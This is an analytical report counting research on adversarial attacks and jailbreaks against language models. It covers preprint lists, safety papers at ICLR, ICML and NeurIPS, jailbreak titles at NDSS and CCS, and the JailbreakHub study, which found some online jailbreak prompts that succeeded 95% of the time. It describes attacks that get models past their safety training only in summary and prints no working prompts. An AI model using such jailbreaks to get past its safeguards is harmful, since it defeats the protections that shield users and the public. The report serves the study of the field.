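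It is harder to tell whether image research has fallen from a later peak. Carlini's list grew by an average of 5.7 papers a day between 2019 and 2025, including papers about language models. If the rate was higher than that by 2022 or 2023, the 3.9 a day in August 2026 could be a real decline. But the number of image papers was almost the same in the two months counted. The evidence is consistent with slower growth since 2019, a plateau or a modest decline, but not with a collapse.

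No published estimate seems to give the language-model share year by year, and the size of the shift since ChatGPT remains unmeasured. SourcePulse's *Adversarial_Examples_Papers by Trustworthy-AI-Group*, an automatic summary of a GitHub project, describes another successor to Carlini's list that includes his entries up to 1 September 2023. Sorting a month of those titles from 2022 or early 2023 would give a starting point for measuring the shift.

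Some image research also carried over to language models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that in Carlini and colleagues' 2023 preprint on aligned models, altered images worked against models that take both images and text. Researchers experienced in altering images could therefore study language models with the same methods. The title count includes such a paper in the language-model group if the model it attacks writes text.

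### What researchers say about the turn

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state as fact that the field's focus has moved to large language models and other generative models. Their paper, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, appeared at ICML 2026. They don't give a count, but Carlini is one of the four authors, and few people have followed the literature as closely.

Their main claim is that the field moved to harder problems before it had solved the easy ones. In the classic image problem, an attacker may change each pixel by a small fixed amount, and succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. Anyone can measure a defence by its accuracy under attack. Even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

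With jailbreaks, each part of that set-up becomes vague. The limit on pixel changes existed because swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog isn't an interesting attack. A language model should never produce harmful output, whatever the input, so there is no natural limit on what an attacker may type. "Harmful" has no formal definition either, and researchers usually use a second language model to judge the answers. Many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters outputs the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score without being secure.

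Searching for the worst-case input is also harder with language models than with image models. For an image, a program can calculate which small change to each pixel would most increase the model's error, then repeat the step. Text consists of separate words and symbols, so this method works poorly on it, and people still find stronger attacks by hand. Reproducing a result can be impossible when a company changes its model without announcing it.

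Rando and colleagues conclude that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. Their warning is about how the field measures itself, and it doesn't show that no defence works. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* cites early results suggesting that filters may protect language models better than they protected image classifiers. Rando and colleagues would reply that nobody can quantify the security of such filters, and that the first evaluations of several defences were too favourable. These views can both be right, since a filter may stop most attackers in practice even though nobody can say how hard it is to bypass.

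Their argument also affects what a paper count means. If there is no limit on what counts as an attack, researchers can keep publishing new attacks without settling whether models have become safer. This may partly explain why *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports about two attack papers for every defence paper, the same ratio as in Lin and colleagues' red-teaming list.

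Research on adversarial examples for images has produced many papers but little security. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini speaks of "hundreds and thousands" of papers on defences against them. *AutoAdvExBench* reports that later analysis has shown more than 30 peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

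## Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019 to 2026

Anyone can post a preprint, so growth on arXiv doesn't show whether the leading machine learning conferences accepted more of this work. The team behind the AI Safety Research Tracker (2026) used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to mid-2026, and the model put 2,328 of them (4.2%) under AI safety. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to the post that presents the results, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. The tracker has no category for jailbreaks, but about a third of its safety papers deal with attacks on models or protection against misuse.

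### How the tracker sorts papers

The language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each paper's title and abstract and chose one of four classes:

- AI safety, which the tracker describes as "frontier & misalignment" (roughly, dangers from the most advanced models and from AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend)
- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

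Each safety paper was then assigned to one of 17 subdomains and scored on a 7-point rubric for how centrally it addresses safety. Every safety paper counts equally in the totals, whatever its score.

The team published its prompts, its code and the model's reasoning for each safety paper, but the post gives no precision or recall for the four classes. The team revised the prompt until the results seemed fair by its own criteria, and the post doesn't describe a separate test on papers labelled by people. The team considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk, but dropped the idea because language models were poor at judging relevance.

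The yearly totals allow a rough check on the model's precision. In 2019, it classified only nine of 2,701 papers as safety papers, so it wrongly included at most 0.3% of that year's papers. At that rate, it would have wrongly included about 37 papers in 2026, or 4% of the 999 it counted. The real error is probably larger, because many more papers now use the vocabulary of safety research. "Alignment training", the second-largest subdomain, is close to ordinary work on making chatbots more helpful, and a model that reads only abstracts will sometimes confuse the two.

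### Larger conferences and a larger share

| Conference year | On AI safety | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.33% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.71% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.66% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 0.96% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.53% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.15% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.07% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.34% |

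From 2023 to 2025, the number of safety papers grew by a factor of 7.4, or 171% a year. Accepted papers of all kinds grew by a factor of 1.85, and safety's share of them grew by a factor of 4.0. If the share had stayed at its 2023 level, the three conferences would have accepted about 187 safety papers in 2025. The rise in share accounts for the other 557 they accepted.

The next table splits the growth in each period in the same way. The last row is an estimate, explained below.

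| Period | Growth factor, safety papers | Growth factor, accepted papers | Growth factor, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | 5.33 | 1.85 | 2.88 |
| 2022 to 2023 | 2.10 | 1.32 | 1.59 |
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.66 | 1.35 | 2.72 |
| 2024 to 2025 | 2.01 | 1.38 | 1.46 |
| 2025 to 2026, ICLR and ICML only (estimate) | 2.36 | 1.72 | 1.37 |

The share of safety papers rose most in 2024, a year later than in the preprints. In 2023, the number of safety preprints in Ma and colleagues' survey grew by a factor of 5.1, while the number of safety papers at these conferences only doubled. Conference deadlines explain much of the lag, since only NeurIPS had a deadline late enough that year to include much work on ChatGPT.

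The conferences grew mainly because they received more submissions. NeurIPS accepted 21% of 6,743 submissions in 2019, according to Paper Copilot's *NIPS statistics*. In 2025 it accepted 5,290 of 21,575, or 24.5%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The tracker doesn't cover rejected papers, so it can't be used to determine whether safety papers made up a larger share of submissions or reviewers became more willing to accept them. The increase in submissions probably had a much larger effect, since reviewers' preferences alone would be hard-pressed to quadruple the share of safety papers when about a quarter of all submissions are accepted.

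### The missing conference in 2026

The 2026 figures don't yet include NeurIPS. The conference was due to notify authors of its decisions on 24 September (*Call For Papers 2026*, 2026), and MCML (2026), a machine learning centre in Munich, already lists 94 main conference papers by its researchers. The conference runs from 6 to 13 December in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, according to the August newsletter from NeurIPS (2026).

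The 999 safety papers counted for 2026 exclude NeurIPS, so comparing them with the 744 of 2025 gives growth of only 34%, which is much too low. A fairer comparison leaves NeurIPS out of both years. In 2025, ICLR accepted 3,703 papers, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics* (2026), and ICML accepted 3,260, according to an official email quoted in the forum thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster*, for a total of 6,963. The tracker's team says that safety's share is similar at all three conferences, so about 6.1% of these, or 423 papers, were probably on safety. On this estimate, the number of safety papers at ICLR and ICML grew by a factor of almost 2.4 in a year.

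Unlike in 2024, that growth came more from the conferences' increasing size than from safety's rising share of papers. ICML doubled in size, to 6,552 accepted papers out of 24,661 submissions, according to its fact sheet (ICML, 2026). Safety's share is still rising, but by a smaller factor each year. If NeurIPS accepts as many papers in 2026 as it did in 2025 and 8.3% of them are on safety, it will add about 440 safety papers, bringing the full-year total to roughly 1,440.

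The tracker's totals of accepted papers are close to other counts in most years. For 2025, the conferences' separate figures add up to 12,253, four more than the tracker's total. For 2026, ICLR (2026) reports 5,355 accepted papers in a review of its selection process. Adding ICML's 6,552 gives 11,907, which is 72 below the tracker's total.

The total for 2021 looks too high. Subtracting the published numbers for ICML and NeurIPS leaves 1,156 papers for ICLR that year, compared with 682 in 2020 and 1,092 in 2022. The total may include duplicates or papers from a separate track. Removing a few hundred papers would raise the share of safety papers in 2021 by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the error hardly affects the trend.

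### Attacks and defences among the safety papers

| Subdomain | Usual meaning | Papers, 2019 to 2026 | Part of all safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as their developers intend | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | Keeping models working when someone tries to make them fail | 298 | 12.8% |
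| Red-teaming | Searching models for failures | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | Filters and other protection against misuse | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI on work that people struggle to check | 164 | 7.0% |
| Eleven others | See below | 267 | 11.5% |

Of the eleven other topics, the largest are evaluations of dangerous capabilities (55 papers), monitoring (53) and multi-agent safety (45). Some topics that safety researchers discuss a lot hardly appear. Control, which means limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do, has nine papers, and AI welfare has two.

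Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards together have 783 papers, or 34% of the total. Each paper has only one subdomain, so none is counted twice. The 783 papers are not a count of jailbreak research, because some concern other kinds of attack and some jailbreak papers may be in other subdomains. For example, a study of how refusal works inside a model would probably be classified under interpretability.

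The post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a similar database that also puts many kinds of work under adversarial robustness. One commenter suggested dividing the category by type of jailbreak, for example by separating attacks that need access to a model's internal workings from those that don't. With such labels, readers could separate jailbreaks from work on image classifiers.

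The tracker's post lists a total of 783 papers on attacks and defences but does not break it down by year. The conferences accepted only 215 safety papers of any kind before 2024, so at least 568 of the 783 must be from 2024 or later. Attack and defence papers therefore made up at most 0.9% of accepted papers from 2019 to 2023, and between 1.7% and 2.4% from 2024 to 2026. Their share rose by a factor of at least 1.8, and probably by much more, since many of the 215 earlier papers were on interpretability and other subjects.

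Adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. As work turned to language models, the classifier could put a new attack under red-teaming and a new filter under safeguards, so the same line of research was spread over adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards. Together, these three subdomains are larger than interpretability, so the change in ranking doesn't mean that researchers lost interest in attacks.

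*Whose Safety?*, the study of AI conferences discussed earlier, found a different trend, with a comparable group of topics rising from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Its categories are wider than the tracker's three, which could explain the higher figure for 2025. Its low figure for 2020 is harder to reconcile with the tracker, where adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain that year. The two projects seem to have defined safety research differently in the early years, when most robustness papers were about images.

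### Only nine safety papers in 2019

The tracker has nine safety papers for 2019, far too few to include that year's research on adversarial examples, which Carlini put at more than one new paper a day. If one in 20 of those papers had reached ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, there would have been about 18, twice the tracker's total for all safety research. Over the whole period, the tracker has 298 papers on adversarial robustness, whereas Carlini's list had 13,697 entries when it stopped, according to Waseda University. Most of those never appeared at the three conferences, but venue alone is unlikely to explain a difference of that size.

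The model may have put the missing papers in one of the other three classes. A paper about a classifier that mislabels altered photographs fits the class for truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI better than the one for safety, because the classifier is unreliable but is neither a frontier model nor misaligned. Papers that present a new training method may be under general capabilities. The 7-point rubric can't correct this, because the model scores only papers that it has already classed as safety.

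Researchers in 2019 often defined safety research differently from the tracker. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, describes a workshop that divided the field into specification, robustness and assurance. Robustness included "worst-case robustness", which covers adversarial examples. The tracker applies a 2026 definition to papers whose authors may have considered themselves safety researchers under an older one.

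This choice has a large effect on measured long-term growth. As an invented example, suppose that the three conferences accepted 100 image-robustness papers in each of 2019 and 2026, and that the tracker put all of them in other classes. Adding them to the safety totals would raise those to 109 and 1,099, and reduce growth since 2019 from a factor of 111 to 10. Growth since 2023 is less sensitive because it starts from 101 papers. Adding 100 papers to each year would reduce growth from 2023 to 2025 from a factor of 7.4 to 4.2.

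It also means that the table can't show a shift in robustness research from images to language models. If a research group published a paper on altered photographs one year and a paper on jailbreaks the next, the tracker would probably count only the second as a safety paper. It would record an extra safety paper, although the group had published just as much robustness research as before. Part of the rise in safety's share since 2023 may therefore come from robustness researchers changing their subject.

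Measuring how much would require sorting the adversarial papers in the other three classes by the system each one attacks or defends. The tracker is a good starting point, since its model processed every accepted paper and its data files are public. The sorted papers could provide a series for peer-reviewed work to compare with the language-model share in Waseda's list.

The border between interpretability and explainable AI causes a smaller problem. The tracker counts interpretability as safety but puts explainable AI in another class, although researchers in both areas try to explain why a model gives a particular output. The border is fuzzy, according to the post, and papers could move across it if authors changed the terms they use. If half of the 657 interpretability papers belonged with explainable AI, attacks and defences would make up 39% of safety papers instead of 34%.

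### Why another estimate gives 2%

ETO's widely reported estimate is that safety makes up about 2% of AI research. Its first analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, with growth of 315%. *Still a drop in the bucket* updated this to about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312%. AI research as a whole had also grown, and safety's share was still about 2%.

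ETO's definition is much broader than the tracker's. Besides robustness, explainability and bias, ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* includes testing and research on how AI systems work with people. It excludes studies of AI research itself and most work on privacy. ETO's definition covers much of the tracker's second and third classes as well as the first, and it would include the image-robustness papers missing from the tracker.

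ETO's second estimate uses a broader definition than the tracker but gives a smaller share, 2% instead of 4.2%, mostly because the two cover different years. The tracker's average includes 2024 to 2026, when the conferences accepted 91% of the safety papers it counts. From 2019 to 2023, close to the period of ETO's estimate, the tracker's share was 0.9%, less than half of ETO's.

The collections also differ. ETO measures safety research as a share of all AI articles with English titles and abstracts in a database of hundreds of millions of articles from every field. Many of those AI articles probably apply existing methods to subjects such as medicine or engineering, where safety research is rare. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS publish mostly new methods and studies of models. The share also varies by country within ETO's collection. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little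 research* reports that safety accounted for 5% of 172,621 AI papers by US authors from 2017 to 2021, but 1% of those from China.

Newer ETO data for 2019 to 2024 include 11,829 safety articles with US authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Articles with US authors grew by 66% over that period, and those with Chinese authors by 365%, while the tracker's count rose from 9 to 370. ETO's measure includes fairness, explainability and older robustness research, so it started from a large base and shows little of the sudden growth in work on language models.

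The 2% and 8.3% figures suit different purposes, and neither is the true share of safety in AI research. ETO's figure is better for AI safety as a whole across all journals and conferences up to 2023. The tracker is more useful for the period in which jailbreak research grew, because it is more recent and separates attacks and defences from other safety work.

### Who wrote the papers

The tracker's team also looked for links between the papers and organisations that specialise in AI safety. A program searched the first page and acknowledgements of each paper for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each name was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention.

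The team retrieved 954 of the 999 safety papers from 2026, and 150 of those 954 (16%) had a link to an organisation or funder on the list. The 45 it could not retrieve were ICML papers whose titles had changed. Even if all 45 had such a link, the share would rise only to 20%. The team estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, which would also make little difference.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to the specialist organisations, but nine papers are too few for a useful percentage. Across all years, about 600 of some 2,300 papers had a link, according to the post. If the team applied the same test throughout, about a third of the papers before 2026 had a link, twice the proportion in 2026. The specialist organisations' output still grew each year, but other researchers' output grew faster.

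The ranking of organisations depends on how the team credits papers. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, led the most papers (48), followed by Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When the team counts every paper with at least one author from an organisation, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Mila's place in the first ranking is doubtful because the classifier was more likely to credit non-commercial organisations than companies. Among funders, Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute.

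These figures cover all safety research, and the post doesn't break them down by subdomain. Attack and defence papers may well have even fewer links to specialist organisations, because many researchers came to jailbreaks from computer security or earlier work on adversarial examples. The list includes only organisations the team chose to track, so a paper without a link may still come from a university group that has worked on safety for years.

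## Jailbreak papers at the four main security conferences

Many jailbreak researchers come from computer security, whose four leading conferences are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), CCS and NDSS. These conferences also cover topics such as encryption, computer chips and phone networks, so language models take up only a small part of their programmes. That part is growing quickly at NDSS, which accepted 4 papers on attacking or defending language models for 2025 and 22 for 2026. The number with "jailbreak" in the title rose from none to five.

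### Five jailbreak titles at NDSS 2026

NDSS accepted 265 papers for its 2026 meeting, according to the symposium's list. Five titles (1.9%) contain "jailbreak" or a longer form of the word. This and the other title counts below were made for this report in October 2026.

- "A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense"
- "Beyond Jailbreak: Unveiling Risks in LLM Applications Arising from Blurred Capability Boundaries"
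- "Bleeding Pathways: Vanishing Discriminability in LLM Hidden States Fuels Jailbreak Attacks"
- "DUALBREACH: Efficient Dual-Jailbreaking via Target-Driven Initialization and Multi-Target Optimization"
- "Odysseus: Jailbreaking Commercial Multimodal LLM-integrated Systems via Dual Steganography"

The list has 262 titles, three fewer than the stated total. If all three missing papers were about jailbreaks, which is very unlikely, the share would be 3.0%.

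"Beyond Jailbreak" is probably about other risks, judging by its title, but a search for "jailbreak" includes it. The same search misses "NeuroStrike: Neuron-Level Attacks on Aligned LLMs", which is probably about defeating a model's safety training. The search seems to make at least one error in each direction, so the total of five may still be about right.

All five papers have first authors at Chinese universities or research institutes, and three have co-authors from companies, including Alibaba and Ant Group. Other work on language model security at NDSS 2026 comes from a wider range of countries, including the United States, Germany, Israel and Singapore. With only five papers, the concentration in China could be partly due to chance.

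### Attacks and defences of all kinds

A second count covers attacks on language models and defences of them more broadly. A title counted if it presents a text-generating language model, or a system built on one, as the target of an attack or as the thing that a defence protects. The count leaves out four kinds of paper:

- those that use a language model as a tool for another security task
- those that only measure how a service moderates content or how safe it is
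- those that protect other people's text or data from language models
- those on cryptographic methods for training or running a model

By this rule, NDSS 2026 has 22 papers, or 8.3% of the total. Seventeen concern how a model or the system around it behaves, including the five jailbreak titles and three on prompt injection. The other five concern privacy or watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify AI-written text. Two of those five are about finding out whether a particular text was in a model's training data.

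A keyword search would have been a poor way to find papers about attacking or defending language models. Of the 262 titles, 37 contain "LLM" or "language model", but only 19 of those papers are relevant, a precision of 51%. The search also misses three relevant papers whose titles don't name a language model, which gives it a recall of 86%. Of the 18 irrelevant results, 12 use a language model to find software bugs, analyse malware or do similar work.

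### Comparison with NDSS 2025 and CCS 2025

The same rules can be applied to two earlier programmes, using the proceedings lists *32nd NDSS 2025* (2025) and *32nd CCS 2025* (2025) from dblp, a public computer science bibliography. NDSS met in February 2025 and CCS in October. The CCS total excludes keynotes, posters, demonstrations and workshops such as AISec.

| Count of titles | NDSS 2025 | CCS 2025 | NDSS 2026 |
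|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 211 | 316 | 265 |
| "Jailbreak" in the title | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Other papers on how language models or their systems behave | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Privacy and watermarks of language models | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| All attacks on and defences of language models | 4 (1.9%) | 16 (5.1%) | 22 (8.3%) |
| Adversarial inputs to other kinds of model | 4 (1.9%) | 7 (2.2%) | 6 (2.3%) |

These three programmes are only part of what the four conferences have published since 2023. The counts leave out IEEE S&P and USENIX Security, so they can't show whether the trend was the same there.

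A few titles are hard to classify. One NDSS 2026 paper is about a backdoor in "LoRA models", which are lightly modified models that may generate either text or images. Including it would raise the NDSS 2026 total to 23. Including a doubtful paper on "Transformer-based NLP models" would raise the NDSS 2025 total to five. Leaving out two borderline CCS papers, one on making AI-written code more secure and one on a safety filter for young users, would lower the CCS total to 14. None of these choices changes the order of the three programmes.

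NDSS published four language model security papers in 2025 and 22 in 2026, an increase by a factor of 5.5. The conference as a whole grew by a factor of 1.26, so these papers' share grew by a factor of 4.4. If their share had stayed the same, NDSS 2026 would have had about five. The exact growth factors mean little because the 2025 count is so small, but a difference this large would rarely arise by chance.

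The rise from zero to five jailbreak titles is weaker evidence. Five papers drawn at random from the 476 in both years combined would all come from 2026 about 5% of the time. The NDSS programme had already included "MASTERKEY: Automated Jailbreaking of Large Language Model Chatbots" in 2024, and USENIX Security 2024 included "Don't Listen To Me: Understanding and Exploring Jailbreak Prompts of Large Language Models". The zeros for NDSS and CCS in 2025 may simply be chance variation in small counts from one meeting to the next.

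The number of papers that use language models as tools grew much less. NDSS had 9 such papers with "LLM" or "language model" in the title in 2025 and 12 in 2026. There were more than twice as many of them as papers on attacking or defending language models in 2025, but only about half as many in 2026. General enthusiasm for language models among security researchers therefore doesn't explain the rise in attack and defence papers.

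### Did language models displace other robustness research?

The last row of the table counts papers with "adversarial" or "evasion" in the title that concern inputs designed to make another kind of machine learning model fail. The targets include traffic-sign recognition, malware detectors and weather forecasts. The count is a minimum because it leaves out papers on tampering with training data, papers on interference with sensors, and robustness papers that use different words in their titles.

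Papers on models other than language models made up about 2% of all three programmes. At NDSS their number rose from 4 to 6 in a year and their share of the programme held steady, while papers on how language models behave rose from 3 to 17. Security researchers seem to have added language models to the systems they study without abandoning the older ones, although a comparison of two years can't rule out an earlier decline.

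The comparison slightly favours language models, because their group includes papers on the software around the model, such as the memory a service uses to speed up its answers. Even without a few of those papers, language models would be the most common target at NDSS 2026, which they were not in 2025.

This agrees with the titles in Waseda's continuation of Carlini's list, where research on images and other systems also remained substantial. The word "jailbreak" is also about as common in both sets of language model titles. It appears in 5 of 22 at NDSS 2026 (23%), compared with 33% in Waseda's list for October 2025 and 14% for August 2026.

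### Several deadlines a year and a round of revision

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS each have one main deadline a year. All four security conferences have more than one submission cycle, such as the summer and fall cycles at NDSS. With two cycles each, they have about eight deadlines a year, so a team that finishes a jailbreak paper in any month can usually submit it to one of them within a few weeks.

Papers from every submission cycle wait for the same annual meeting, so more deadlines don't always mean faster publication. Authors submit to the NDSS summer cycle in spring and to the fall cycle in summer, and both groups present the following February. Summer-cycle papers are presented about ten months after submission, and fall-cycle papers after six or seven.

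Reviewers at security conferences can also ask for a revision instead of rejecting a paper. The authors then have weeks or months to run more experiments, and the same reviewers usually judge the result. This can delay publication by one cycle or even until the next year's meeting. At the machine learning conferences, authors can reply to reviews and make small changes, but a paper that needs major new work normally has to be submitted elsewhere.

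Long revisions are a particular problem for jailbreak research because the company behind a tested model may replace it before the revision is finished. Reviewers may then ask for results on the new model. The published paper will be more thorough than the preprint, but its attack may already be out of date.

Because of these delays, almost all the work in the NDSS 2026 programme dates from 2025 or earlier, so its five jailbreak titles should be compared with the preprints of 2025, not those of 2026. The NDSS 2025 programme covers research up to the summer of 2024. Jailbreak preprints were already numerous by then, so delay alone doesn't explain why the programme had no jailbreak titles.

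The NDSS summer cycle grew from 74 accepted papers for 2025 to 113 for 2026 (up 53%), while the fall cycle grew from 137 to 152 (up 11%). Counting only one cycle would misrepresent the conference's growth.

### A stated attacker and a realistic system

Security reviewers generally expect a paper to include a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know, and what they can do. For a jailbreak, the attacker might be an ordinary customer who can send messages to a chatbot and read the replies but can't see inside the model. That customer couldn't use an attack that requires the model's internal values.

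Machine learning papers may also describe an attacker, but machine learning reviewers often give more weight to a new method or a better benchmark score. Security reviewers are more likely to ask whether the attack would work on a product people use.

The titles reflect this interest in real systems. Of the 17 papers at NDSS 2026 on how language models behave, 11 name something larger than the model, such as an agent, an application or a commercial service. For example, "Odysseus" concerns "commercial" systems, and "ThinkTrap" concerns services whose inner workings the attacker can't see. Two more of the 17 present security architectures, which arrange the parts of an AI application so that a failure in one does less damage to the rest.

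Six of the 16 language model papers at CCS 2025 study systems that look up documents before answering, more than any other kind of system. None of the 22 at NDSS 2026 mentions such a system in its title. Topics differ a good deal between conferences, which is a reason not to treat any one conference as typical of the field.

The balance between attack and defence also differs. By title, 11 of the 17 NDSS papers are on attacks or risks, 4 are on defences and 2 are on both. Of the 8 CCS papers, 3 are on attacks and 5 are on defences. The combined ratio of 14 attack papers to 9 defence papers is lower than the two-to-one ratio in Lin and colleagues' red-teaming list. Titles are an uncertain guide because a paper named after an attack may also propose a defence.

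Rando and colleagues complain that jailbreak research has no natural limits. A threat model can supply some, by restricting what the attacker sees, how many attempts they get and which parts of a system they control. Attacks that share a threat model are easier to compare. But a threat model doesn't define what counts as a harmful answer, so two papers with identical attackers may still report success rates that can't be compared.

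### From forum posts to print: the JailbreakHub study

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Backes and colleagues, 2024), one of the best-known jailbreak papers at a security conference, shows both the delays at these conferences and the kind of research they favour. It used a collection and testing framework called JailbreakHub to study 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023.

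Much of the paper is about the people who write jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues identified 131 jailbreak communities and found that prompts were increasingly moving from online forums to websites that collect prompts. They also found 28 user accounts that had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Security researchers often study the markets for stolen passwords or malware in much the same way.

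The team then tested the prompts on six language models, using 107,250 samples that covered 13 forbidden scenarios. Five prompts had a success rate of 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days. That is stronger evidence of a practical problem than a high success rate alone, since anyone could have copied the prompt in that time. However, the 95% applies to the best five prompts and is weak evidence of how well a typical one works.

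Shen and colleagues describe prompt injection as one jailbreak strategy, whereas OWASP classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Their paper is about jailbreaks, but a search for either term would find its abstract.

The paper appeared at CCS 2024, in October 2024. NetApp, a data storage company that employs one of the paper's authors, lists it on its website under "ACM CCS 2025". But that entry dates from 10 December 2024, ten months before the 2025 meeting, and the paper isn't in dblp's list for CCS 2025.

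| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | Earliest prompts in the collection |
| August 2023 | First preprint, with 666 jailbreak prompts |
| December 2023 | Latest prompts in the published collection |
| October 2024 | Publication at CCS 2024, with 1,405 jailbreak prompts |

The JailbreakHub study took about 14 months to go from preprint to proceedings, while "Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" reached NeurIPS five months after its preprint. The JailbreakHub study more than doubled in size during those 14 months. Its published version includes prompts from December 2023, so it can't have been finished before then, and reviewing explains only part of the delay.

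This paper's history also complicates counts by year. It would appear under 2023 in a list of preprints, under 2024 in a list of conference papers, and under 2025 in a list based on NetApp's label. For a conference with a handful of jailbreak papers a year, one misdated paper could noticeably change the trend.

### Papers that put the literature in order

Security conferences also publish systematisation of knowledge papers, which are surveys that usually have "SoK" in their titles. IEEE S&P's 2026 programme includes one on the robustness of language models against jailbreaks. Its acceptance suggests that reviewers thought the literature was too large and disorderly for newcomers to follow.

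A systematisation is weak evidence of size, though, because it depends on someone choosing to write it. NDSS 2026 accepted four papers marked "SoK", on secure hardware, cryptographic directories, the Linux kernel and weaknesses in sensors. None was about language models, although the conference accepted 22 papers on attacking or defending them. dblp's listing for IEEE S&P the year before, *46th SP 2025* (2025), includes a systematisation of ways to check whether a machine learning system used copyrighted data.

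*Chasing Shadows*, the study of flaws in language model security research, is also in the NDSS 2026 programme. It examined 72 papers from leading security and software engineering venues in 2023 and 2024, and found at least one flaw in each. Some of those papers use language models as tools, so 72 is not a count of jailbreak papers.

One of the flaws is that some papers don't identify exactly which version of a model they tested. Two jailbreak papers may then report different success rates for "GPT-4" because OpenAI changed the model between the experiments, and readers can't tell whether the attack with the higher rate is more effective.

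### Changes at the conferences

For 2025, USENIX Security reduced its submission cycles from three to two, asked authors to make their research results public or explain why they couldn't, and added guidelines and an extra page for ethics (USENIX, *Announcement and Call for Papers*, 2024). These changes apply to every subject, and the announcement doesn't attribute them to machine learning or language model submissions.

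Publishing a jailbreak paper's results may mean publishing working attacks, which helps other researchers check the claims but also helps people who want to misuse the models. The new policy lets authors withhold material if they give a reason. If many do, other teams will find it harder to reproduce their attacks, and benchmarks such as the one by Fang and colleagues will lack some of the newest methods.

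CCS 2025 had ten sessions called "Machine Learning and Security", which contained 54 of the 316 papers (17%). Only applied cryptography had more papers, with 60 in 11 sessions. Of the 16 papers on attacking or defending language models, 11 were in the machine learning sessions. The other five were in sessions on privacy, software security and usability, so a count based on session names would have missed them.

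One CCS session had language models in its name, "LLMs and Web Security #1". Its three papers were about solving CAPTCHAs, the rules that tell web crawlers which pages to avoid, and deciphering deliberately obscured code. None was about attacking or defending a language model.

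## Language-processing conferences and the indexed literature

Security and machine learning conferences publish only part of the peer-reviewed literature on attacking language models. In *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Singh and Gupta (2026) found 410 papers on the subject by searching Scopus and Web of Science, two commercial databases that index thousands of journals and conference proceedings. The annual meeting of the ACL published more of these papers than any other conference they list. Their headline growth rate of 114.07% a year is much less informative, because they probably calculated it from a single paper in 2022 and an unfinished count for 2026.

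### How Singh and Gupta found their papers

A paper had to match all three parts of the query, but one term from each part was enough.

| Part of the query | Terms |
|---|---|
| Model | "large language model", "LLM" and their plurals |
| Attack | "prompt injection", "jailbreak", "jailbreaking", "data leakage", "model leakage", "model extraction", "membership inference", "model inversion" |
| Field | "security", "vulnerability", "vulnerabilities" |

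The search covered journal articles and conference papers in English from 2021 to 2025, and none from 2021 qualified. The two databases returned 475 records in total. Software removed 65 duplicates by comparing titles, authors and DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications), which left 410.

Five of the eight attack terms concern stealing a model or the data behind it. Membership inference, for example, means finding out whether a particular text was in the training data. A privacy paper can therefore qualify without mentioning jailbreaks. In machine learning, "data leakage" can also mean that test questions slipped into the training data and inflated a model's score. A paper that uses language models to find software vulnerabilities and warns about this problem would match all three parts of the query.

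Singh and Gupta didn't read the 410 papers to remove irrelevant ones, and they acknowledge that some may mention these attacks only in passing. The total is therefore not a count of jailbreak research, and the share of relevant papers is unknown.

The query also misses some jailbreak papers. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 jailbreak attacks, but neither its title nor its abstract contains "security", "vulnerability" or "vulnerabilities". The search would find it only if one of those words were among its keywords. This may happen fairly often, since databases add their own index terms. "Network security" is one of the most prominent keywords in the collection, although few jailbreak papers are about networks. But the results then depend on how each database labels its papers.

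### The leading sources and most cited papers

| Source | Papers |
|---|---|
| Lecture Notes in Computer Science | 34 |
| Annual meeting of the ACL | 24 |
| NeurIPS | 10 |
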